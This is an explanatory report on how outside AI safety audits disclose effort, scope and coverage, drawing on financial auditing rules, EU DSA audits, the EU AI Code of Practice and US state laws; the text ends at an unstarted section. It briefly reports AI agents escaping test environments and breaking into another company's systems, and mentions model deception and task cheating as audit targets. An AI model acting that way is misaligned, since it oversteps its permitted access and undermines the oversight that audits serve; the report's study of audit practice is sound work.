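# Whether audit effort and scope disclosure can show that an AI developer's safety areas were examined

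## What is an AI safety audit, and what do effort, coverage and scope mean?

An AI safety audit is an examination, by people outside the company, of an AI developer's models or of how the developer keeps them safe. Auditors come from non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and, more recently, consulting firms. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, counts only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Some publish their reports in full, and most readers will go straight to the sentence about whether the auditors found anything serious.

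Suppose two teams audit the same AI developer and both report "no serious problems found". The first team has six people, who spend five weeks testing several versions of the model with its safety filters switched off, reading internal documents and interviewing staff. The second has two people, who spend two days typing requests into the public interface. A reader can tell how different the audits were only if the teams also report how long they worked, what they set out to examine and what the developer let them see.

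### What outside parties do at AI developers

The most familiar kind of work is testing a model. According to NPR, researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to learn what it can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and sometimes to look for bad behaviour such as lying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes tests in which outsiders use methods they choose themselves from work in which they mainly supply the developer with expertise or labour. For example, a biologist who designs a test at the developer's request may do useful work without checking any safety claim.

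Outsiders can also review what the developer has already written. They may re-run the developer's tests to see whether they get the same numbers, check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a review of test design cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test, and a review of the reasoning relies on documents that describe the intended system, which may differ from the one in operation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as an early example and places it on the lowest of its four proposed assurance levels.

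An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. The investigator tries to find out what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. This makes the investigation narrower than a general review, but often deeper.

The broadest type of audit examines the whole organisation, including who decides on a release, how well the company guards its models, and whether staff follow the written rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make the company as a whole their top priority. In January 2026 they knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of an AI developer's risk culture or internal processes.

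This report also takes its terms from their paper. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as measuring how often a model produces working attack code. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's stated figure for the computing power used in training. *Assessment* covers either or both. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For audits of the most advanced ("frontier") developers, Brundage and colleagues also require deep and secure access to information that is not public. They judged at the end of 2025 that auditing in this full sense did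 not yet exist.

Ordinary usage is looser. Companies, journalists and governments use "auditor", "evaluator" and "assessor" roughly interchangeably, so it is safest to read *auditor* broadly, as any outside party that examines a developer's models or practices and reports on them, whatever it calls itself.

### Ten safety areas

A *safety area* is a part of a developer's work that an audit could examine. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Dividing all of this into areas that one team could plausibly take on gives a list of ten.

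| | Safety area | What an auditor would want to know | Material that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological and chemical misuse | Can the model help somebody make such a weapon? | Model versions that do not refuse requests; subject specialists |
| 2 | Cyber misuse | Can it help somebody break into computer systems? | Model versions that do not refuse requests; practice targets |
| 3 | Misuse safeguards | Do filters and refusals stop dangerous requests? | The product as customers get it; the power to switch filters on and off |
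| 4 | Model behaviour | Does the model deceive people, cheat at tasks or pursue the wrong goal? | Records of its reasoning; its internal workings |
| 5 | Autonomous AI research | Could it carry out AI research with little human help? | Internal test results; staff interviews |
| 6 | Internal use and monitoring | How do staff use and test unreleased models, and what confines and watches those models? | Monitoring tools; system logs |
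| 7 | Security | Could anyone steal or tamper with the models or with user data? | Security documents; trial break-ins |
| 8 | Effects on users | Does the product encourage dependence, delusion or self-harm? | User complaints; incident reports |
| 9 | Computing power and training runs | Are there models or training runs that the auditor has not heard of? | Records of how the company used its computers |
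| 10 | Governance and incident response | Who takes the safety decisions, and do they follow the company's own rules? | Board minutes; decision logs; interviews |

The borders between the areas are partly a matter of convenience. Someone else might split biology from chemistry, or group the safeguards with the two kinds of misuse, and get a different number of areas. The areas also depend on one another. For example, good filters on the public product (area 3) do little against a thief who copies the model itself (area 7) and runs it without them.

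### Effort, scope and coverage

*Audit effort* means the resources used in the examination: person-days, queries to the model, computing power and interviews. Six people working five five-day weeks, for example, put in 150 person-days. The other units don't convert neatly into person-days, since one engineer can start a hundred thousand automated queries in a morning. Money is a rough common measure. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an engagement at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the deepest kinds would cost several million dollars a year.

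*Scope* is what the auditor and the developer agreed the audit would cover, including the areas, models, dates and questions. Models and dates are easy to overlook. A developer usually has several models, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate report on the flagship model can therefore mislead anyone who takes it as a report on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from only a part. Dates matter because developers keep changing their systems, and a new tool or a relaxed filter can alter the risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

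*Coverage* is the share of a stated whole that the auditor examined, so the figure depends on which whole is used. Suppose the five-week team agreed to examine four areas: biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse, model behaviour, and internal use and monitoring. It examined the first three, but the developer declined its request to see the monitoring logs for the fourth. Its coverage is three quarters of its scope, or three tenths of the list above. The two-day team agreed to examine only the two kinds of misuse and sent the public model some questions on each. It can truthfully report that it covered its whole scope, which is two tenths of the same list.

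Calculating either figure requires a complete list to divide by. Such a list is easy enough to get for areas, but for models and training runs the auditor may depend on the developer to say what exists. Brundage and colleagues use the term *completeness problem* for the task of confirming that nothing important is missing.

The refused logs are a *scope limitation*, which is anything relevant that the auditor could not examine, whether because the developer refused access, the auditor ran out of days, or for any other reason. Internal use and monitoring is an *unexamined area* for the five-week team, because the audit gathered no evidence of its own on it. An *attestation* is a formal statement by the developer that something is true, which the auditor has not checked. If the developer signed one saying that its monitoring works, the area would still be unexamined.

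The same team also examined model behaviour, however, and found no problem there, which is called a *clean result*. Brundage and colleagues give an example of how to report one. Their example sentence first states that the auditor worked for three weeks through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and then reports "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". It therefore gives the effort, the access and the area along with the finding. How much a clean result shows depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that the examination would have found a serious problem if there was one. Hardly any auditor can put a number on this probability, but it may differ between the two invented teams.

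Developers often ask for confidential material to be removed from a report before it is published. In a *redaction statement*, the auditor says publicly whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Access* covers the models, data, documents and staff that the auditor could use. Access to the model itself can be black-box, which means the auditor sends requests and reads the answers but cannot look inside. The two-day team had the most basic form of black-box access. A developer can make this access much more useful by offering several versions of the model, or versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, so that the auditor can see what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

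Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate text it writes before answering) or the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. With the weights, an auditor can trace what happens inside the model as it processes a request.

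None of these three kinds of access includes the company's documents, source code or staff. Brundage and colleagues class that material separately as "outside-the-box", so a team can have read many internal memos and still have only black-box access to the model. The labels are not entirely consistent, since the paper's glossary counts training data as part of white-box access, while a table in its appendix puts the same data outside the box. A report that lists what the team could open is therefore more informative than one that gives only the access label. At the time of the paper, most outside evaluators had black-box access and little else.

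### The White House accord of September 2026

These definitions have become more urgent since 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The signatories committed to four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports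 and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

The accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and it doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use or whether anyone must publish the results. On 3 December the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is hard to tell from that phrase whether the auditor is to monitor the models or, as in September, to check the company's controls, which is a different job. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says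 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

For now, the developer usually decides these matters. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which in practice lets the company choose both. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts are mostly private and negotiated case by case, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

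SecureBio and OpenAI agreed that SecureBio would test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its scope to fit the five days, but disclosed that it got four.

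## What do auditing standards and laws require auditors to disclose about effort and scope?

SecureBio disclosed its lost day voluntarily, but financial auditors have worked for decades under detailed rules on such gaps. Those rules focus on the evidence auditors collect rather than the number of days they spend collecting it. An auditor who has seen too little evidence to support an opinion must tell the reader so, in standard wording set by the profession. The EU borrowed much of this system when it required large online platforms to hire auditors. Lawmakers have so far adopted much less of it for AI developers.

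### Evidence and assurance

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free from *material misstatement*, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. To do this, the auditor needs "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. Even ten thousand invoices are weak evidence that a company's customers exist if the company printed the invoices itself. A letter from the company's bank is strong evidence, but only about one account. Similarly, in an AI audit, a hundred thousand automated queries to a model with its filters switched on may reveal a lot about the filters but very little about what the model could do without them.

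How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the level of assurance the auditor has agreed to give. *Reasonable assurance* is a high but not absolute level of confidence that lets the auditor state a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture. *Limited assurance* takes less work and supports only a weaker conclusion, usually that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Many AI evaluators state conclusions of this second kind. The example sentence on cyberattacks from Brundage and colleagues is close to the standard wording for limited assurance.

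ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, requires every report to summarise the work behind its conclusion. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor must also state that the procedures were less extensive than those for reasonable assurance, and that the assurance is substantially lower as a result. The standard requires this because readers cannot interpret "nothing came to our attention" without knowing how thoroughly the auditor looked. It requires a description of the work but not the number of hours. South Korea is unusual in making companies disclose the hours their financial auditors worked.

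### Qualified opinions, disclaimers and adverse opinions

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705), from the IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, sets the rules for when an auditor cannot get enough evidence. The standard also calls this a limitation on scope. It can have three kinds of cause: events outside the company's control, such as a fire that destroyed the records; the nature or timing of the audit, such as the auditor being appointed too late to watch the stock count; and limits that management imposes.

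Under ISA 705, being unable to perform a particular procedure is not a scope limitation if the auditor can get the same evidence another way. Suppose a retailer's managers refuse to let the auditor watch the annual stock count. If this looks likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor takes the matter to the board and also looks for other ways to get the evidence, such as counting the stock a month later and working backwards through the sales and delivery records.

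If it doesn't work, the auditor has to judge how much damage an undetected error could do. If an error could be material but would be confined to the stock figure, and stock is a small part of the business, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter described. But if stock makes up most of the retailer's assets, an error there could undermine the accounts as a whole. The auditor must then withdraw from the audit or, where withdrawal is impracticable or the law forbids it, issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that the auditor expresses no opinion on the accounts.

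The choice between the two outcomes depends on whether the possible effects are *pervasive*. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific items in the accounts, if they could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the rest. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

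An *adverse opinion* is as serious as a disclaimer, but it means the auditor has obtained the necessary evidence. That evidence shows that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

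A qualified opinion can therefore result from a known error or from missing evidence, and readers can tell which from the wording. The auditor writes "except for the effects" for a known error and "except for the possible effects" for missing evidence. When evidence is missing, the report must also explain why. In a disclaimer, the auditor must write that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them.

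Several other rules in the standard are meant to keep readers from being falsely reassured. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. The report also may not normally include the usual discussion of key audit matters, because a detailed account of work on other items could make the accounts look more credible than they are. The IAASB also rules out phrases such as "subject to" in a qualified opinion because they are not clear or forceful enough.

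AI auditors aren't required to do any of this. Under rules like these, the invented five-week team, whose request for monitoring logs the developer declined, would have asked the developer to reconsider, gone to the board, and looked for substitute evidence, perhaps by staging a harmless violation to see whether the monitors raised an alarm. It would have taken these steps before writing "except for the possible effects" of what it could not see, and it would have given the reason. Judging whether those effects could be pervasive would be harder than in accounting, however. A set of accounts is a defined whole, so an auditor can estimate how far an error in one item could spread, but AI developers don't publish anything comparable about their safety.

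ISA 705 also requires disclosure of gaps, not effort. A financial auditor that is satisfied with its evidence can give a clean opinion without disclosing how many hours the work took. Readers accept this partly because regulators inspect audit firms and can review their files, but AI auditors currently have no equivalent inspectors.

### The Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. If the auditor could not audit some element or express an opinion, its report must explain the circumstances and the reasons (text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details and requires reasonable assurance, the higher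 of the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

The regulation requires the platform and the auditor to sign an agreement that lists every obligation to be audited, attach it to the report, and make any later changes explicit. The auditor then reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it can't reach one with reasonable assurance, it must explain why. The platform must give the auditor access to all the data it needs, along with staff, premises, computer systems and test environments.

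The requirements on effort are looser. The agreement must give the start and end dates of the audit procedures, and the report must justify the size of any sample. A template has entries for each team member's name and a description of their work. A reader of a report that follows these rules can learn how many people took part and over how many months, but not how many person-days they worked, since a listed team member may have spent a week on the audit or most of a year. The regulation's preamble says that the agreement should also specify "the allocation of resources", but the binding list of contents in Article 7 omits it.

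Auditors must also include an analysis of *detection risk* for each obligation. This is the risk that they miss a relevant misstatement in what the platform told them, so it is closely related to one minus the detection probability. The regulation does not require auditors to give a number for this risk.

The audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows how the duty to explain gaps works in practice. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It lists ten provisions on which BDO reached no conclusion, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society, deceptive design, the public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. The European Commission had opened formal proceedings against X on all ten, and BDO said it could not design adequate tests without knowing what evidence or criteria the Commission was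 using.

BDO disclosed a second, less conspicuous limit. X had reported no relevant events during the period for 14 further obligations, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its procedures and did not test whether the procedures worked. Another 51 requirements received a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion. These two groups and the ten requirements on which BDO reached no conclusion add up to 75. BDO also says it expressed conclusions on 75 requirements, so it is unclear whether that total includes the ten. Coverage is a little under nine tenths either way, and lower without the 14 obligations.

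The reader learns of the gap and the reason for it, as the law intends. The overall verdict is much harder to interpret. The regulation provides the same three labels for the whole audit as for each obligation, and none of them covers a case where the auditor could not reach a conclusion. BDO chose "Negative" but added that the verdict would have been "Positive with comments" without the ten open provisions. Under the regulation, an overall "negative" requires at least one negative conclusion, and X had none, so a literal reading of the definitions would have given X "positive with comments" despite the gap. BDO also put "Qualified" in brackets after "Negative", then wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion on X's compliance, which is how an accountant words a disclaimer. The passage therefore combines three outcomes that ISA 705 treats as separate.

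Other auditors handled the same obstacle differently. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of Commission investigations, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), a comparison of 23 audits by a firm that itself audits TikTok. Even when there is no gap, readers learn little from the overall opinion, because one negative conclusion is enough to make it negative. In KPMG's comparison, 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines received a "negative" overall opinion, although only about 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative.

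A report's layout can also make a gap in the audit harder to notice. An appendix to the X report lists the ten provisions in a summary headed "Not Applicable Sub Articles", next to duties that fall on regulators or on smaller companies. A colour code marks the ten as under investigation, but someone who reads only the heading could easily conclude that the rules on deceptive design don't apply to X.

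### Is a regulator's investigation a good reason not to audit?

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a provision because a regulator is examining it. In the first round of audits, in 2024, the accounting firm EY left 14 provisions without a conclusion for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might hold significant evidence to the contrary. EY also wrote that Meta had imposed no limits on its work. Holznagel adds that audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

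The auditors have a point about positive conclusions, since it would be rash to certify with high confidence that a platform complies when the regulator may have undisclosed evidence that it doesn't. But auditors can still run tests and report the results, and the concern hardly applies to a negative conclusion, which the regulator's evidence could only strengthen.

The Commission opened proceedings on X's risk assessments during the period covered by X's 2024 audit, but X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was still able to examine them. Holznagel reports that FTI wrote in its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective process. X then hired BDO for the following year. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the switch as a way to avoid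 acting on FTI's recommendations. The public record on X's risk assessments went from a critical finding to no conclusion within a year, while the Commission's investigation stayed open.

On 5 December 2025, a few months after BDO's audit, the Commission fined X €120 million. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three grounds: the blue checkmark for "certified" accounts misled users, the advertisement archive had failings, and so did researchers' access to data. All three fall under provisions on which BDO had reached no conclusion. BDO's reason was the same investigation that led to the fine, so the case can't show how often unexamined areas contain breaches in general. It does show that a reader would have been wrong to treat those ten provisions as probably fine because the audited ones were.

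A company's summary of its own audit can also leave out gaps. When Meta (2024) published its first reports, it announced that over 90% of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". That percentage excludes every provision on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For Facebook, these provisions included the rules on assessing systemic risks and protecting minors.

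Auditors do not report every limit as a gap. Holznagel found that EY, under the heading "Inherent limitations" in its audit of YouTube, declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". He found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. The auditors nevertheless reached conclusions on obligations that depend on those systems, such as YouTube's duty to disclose how its recommendations work. To assess that duty, EY's work included comparing the recommender's documentation and code with the public description. This is a real check, but much narrower than most readers would expect from a "positive" conclusion about an algorithm.

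Two reviews suggest that the reports also vary in how well they describe the work. KPMG found that some auditors set out their testing method in a table, while others did not consistently state how they had tested each obligation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommender systems, the profiling of minors for advertising, and advertisements that use sensitive personal data. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It attributed part of the problem to the regulation, which requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but doesn't define how much is enough. Most of the techniques also come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably still work tomorrow. The same can't be assumed for a recommender system that changes with its users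 or an AI model that its developer keeps updating.

### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as a source of "systemic risk". These companies can show that they meet the duties by following a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The European Commission notes that the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only this small group of companies.

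In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code or could not find a suitably qualified evaluator. If a model had no outside evaluation, it may have been exempt, the developer may have failed to find an evaluator, or the developer may have broken its commitment.

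Where evaluators do take part, the Code addresses effort mainly by saying that developers should give them "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not explain what this means in practice. "Appropriate" may refer to best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", and the Code doesn't specify which kinds of access belong to each. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to fill the gap. As written, the Code could support an evaluation of either four days or four weeks.

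The Code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, which should describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received. This comes closer to disclosing effort than anything in ISA 705. But the report goes to a regulator, and the public has no general right to see the full version.

The EU has also been slow to decide who counts as a suitable evaluator. In June 2026, the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

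### American laws on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of those risks.

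"Extent" could cover both effort and scope, but SB 53 doesn't specify a unit for either. A developer might report 150 person-days of testing in two safety areas, or might write only that "several outside experts contributed". It could also truthfully report that nobody from outside took part, because the law doesn't require an outside assessment. The duty to disclose falls on the developer, so SB 53 doesn't require an evaluator to tell the public if it ran out of time or if the developer withheld certain documents.

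SB 53's provisions on incidents are also narrow. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a developer must report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 therefore did not settle what an outside investigator should examine or disclose.

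New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These requirements have developers describe their own work and do not include an annual independent audit.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Most of the law applies from the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028, so there are no reports yet to show how auditors will describe their hours, their access or what they could not see. Because the audits are mandatory, a missing audit at a covered developer should be a sign from 2028 that something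 went wrong, whereas in California it may only reflect the developer's choice.

Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would impose audit requirements on frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal on outside assessment, is not law. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

The DSA requires full disclosure of scope and gaps, and a partial record of effort. The EU Code calls for effort and access but doesn't specify how much of either. SB 53 requires general disclosure of outside involvement. The RAISE Act's main duties don't cover the effort or scope of an outside audit. SB 315 sets how often audits must take place.

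### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and these can provide some evidence on how mandatory audits work before the first Illinois audits take place. The city's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

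If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The published summary must state where the data came from and how many applicants they cover, which gives readers some information about scope, but it doesn't have to state how long the auditor worked.

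For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers were publishing the documents the law requires. The students recorded whether the documents were there and what the search was like for a prospective applicant. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The researchers explain that outsiders can't tell whether most of the 373 were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool and doesn't have to publish the decision. The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other evidence.

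When the students found no audit report, the employer might not have been using an automated tool, or might have been using one that recruiters treated as a minor factor, which the law doesn't cover. It might also have been using a covered tool illegally, or have posted the report where the students, like most applicants, failed to find it. The employer's website doesn't show which of these is true. Wright and colleagues call this result *null compliance*, because the missing report shows neither that the employer broke the law nor that it obeyed.

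The published reports may also be misleading. Nearly all of them gave impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer that received a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never covered it, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may help explain the good figures. If so, the 18 reports are a poor guide to the tools used by the other 373 employers.

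A small change to the law would have made it easier to tell why an employer had published no audit. The city could have required every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool, with a short reason. Some of these attestations would be mistaken or dishonest, but they would give inspectors a specific claim to check, which they don't have when an employer publishes nothing.

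## When does finding nothing count as evidence that nothing is wrong?

In New York, nobody could tell from a missing audit whether an employer had broken the law. An audit that reports no problems leaves a different doubt, because there may have been no problems or the auditor may have missed them. We can weigh these two explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The inputs are *p*, the probability before the audit that there is a serious flaw, and *d*, the detection probability.

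### Bayes' rule

Suppose that, before the audit, a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw in some safety area at 20%. Of 1,000 developers in the same position, 200 would have the flaw and 800 wouldn't. If audits never raise false alarms, all 800 sound developers get a clean result. An audit with a detection probability of 90% also gives a clean result to 20 of the 200 flawed developers, so 20 of its 820 clean results, or 2.4%, are for developers with the flaw. An audit with a detection probability of 10% misses 180 of the 200, so the share is 180 of 980, or 18.4%. A clean result from the 10% audit therefore barely lowers the reader's estimate, from 20% to 18.4%.

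In general, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and the audit misses it. The denominator is the chance of a clean result, whether the audit missed the flaw or there was no flaw.

Readers will disagree about *p*, but they can still agree on how informative an audit was, because a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d* whatever *p* was. Someone who trusts the developer may start at 5% and a critic at 50%. The audit with a 90% detection probability divides the odds by ten for both, which takes the first reader to about 0.5% and the critic to about 9%.

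A clean result is therefore always some evidence that a flaw is absent if the audit had any chance of finding it, though that evidence may be too weak to matter. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence applies to an unexamined area. There *d* is zero and the probability of a flaw stays the same, unless the reason the area was not examined is itself informative, as a refusal of access may be.

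Real auditors raise false alarms, which make a clean result less informative. An auditor who failed developers by tossing a coin would catch half of the flawed ones, but a clean result would not be evidence that a developer was sound, because half of the sound developers would fail too.

### Eddington's net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies fish examining a net's catch. The scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures that this net can't catch. The scientist dismisses the objection, saying "what my net can't catch isn't fish."

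Eddington was writing about physics, and the net stood for the senses and intellectual equipment that physicists use to observe the world. An auditor can't treat whatever the net can't catch as outside the subject, as the ichthyologist did, because a flaw can do harm even if the auditor's methods could not have found it.

One hypothesis is that the sea holds no small fish, and another is that half of its fish are small. A net with a two-inch mesh would catch no small fish under either hypothesis, so its catch gives no reason to prefer one. If the ichthyologist instead uses a fine mesh and catches ten fish, all of them large, that catch is evidence for the first hypothesis, even if it looks identical to the other catch. If half the fish were small, a catch like this would happen only about once in a thousand casts. The same reasoning applies to fossils. Failing to find an intermediate form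 between two species counts against their common ancestry only to the extent that searchers would probably have found one if it had existed, and few animals leave fossils.

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* describes the net as one source of a *selection effect*, which arises when an instrument samples only part of what its user wants to know about. Casting the same net again doesn't remove the effect. The two-day team from the earlier example has this problem with biological misuse if the public filters block every request, whether or not the model behind them could give instructions for making a weapon.

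### Hours and access in one formula

A simple model can show how effort and access combine. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers:

d = a(1 − e^(−λh))

Here *h* is the number of hours the team works, λ (lambda) is the rate at which it discovers a flaw it can see, and *a* is the share of flaws it can see with the access given. In Eddington's terms, *a* depends on the mesh and *h* on the number of casts.

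Let λ be 0.02. The team then has about a 2% chance of finding a visible flaw in any given hour, and needs 50 hours on average to find it. The chance of missing a visible flaw for 100 hours is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so the chance of finding it is about 86.5%. If the developer gives full access, every flaw is visible (a = 1), and a clean result lowers the reader's probability that a flaw exists from 20% to about 3.3%. If only three flaws in ten are visible (a = 0.3), the detection probability drops to about 26%, and a clean result after the same 100 hours lowers the reader's probability only to about 15.6%.

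The table gives the probability of a flaw after a clean result for other amounts of work.

| Hours worked | All flaws visible (a = 1) | 30% of flaws visible (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14.9% |

With restricted access, the first 100 hours achieve most of what unlimited time could. A team with full access reaches the same 14.9% in about 18 hours.

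A reader of a real audit may learn *h* from the report and can guess at *a* from a list of what the auditor could open. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the team's skill and on how well hidden the flaw is. Assuming a constant λ also overstates how much long audits show, because people tend to find the easy flaws first. Access probably affects how fast a team finds flaws as well as which ones it can see, since a team that can read the source code may find in an hour what would otherwise take a week. Experiments on access can test how far the pattern in the table holds.

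An auditor's own results sometimes show that more effort would have found more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on practice networks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens, the model's failure to complete an attack might only have reflected the budget.

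### The rule of three

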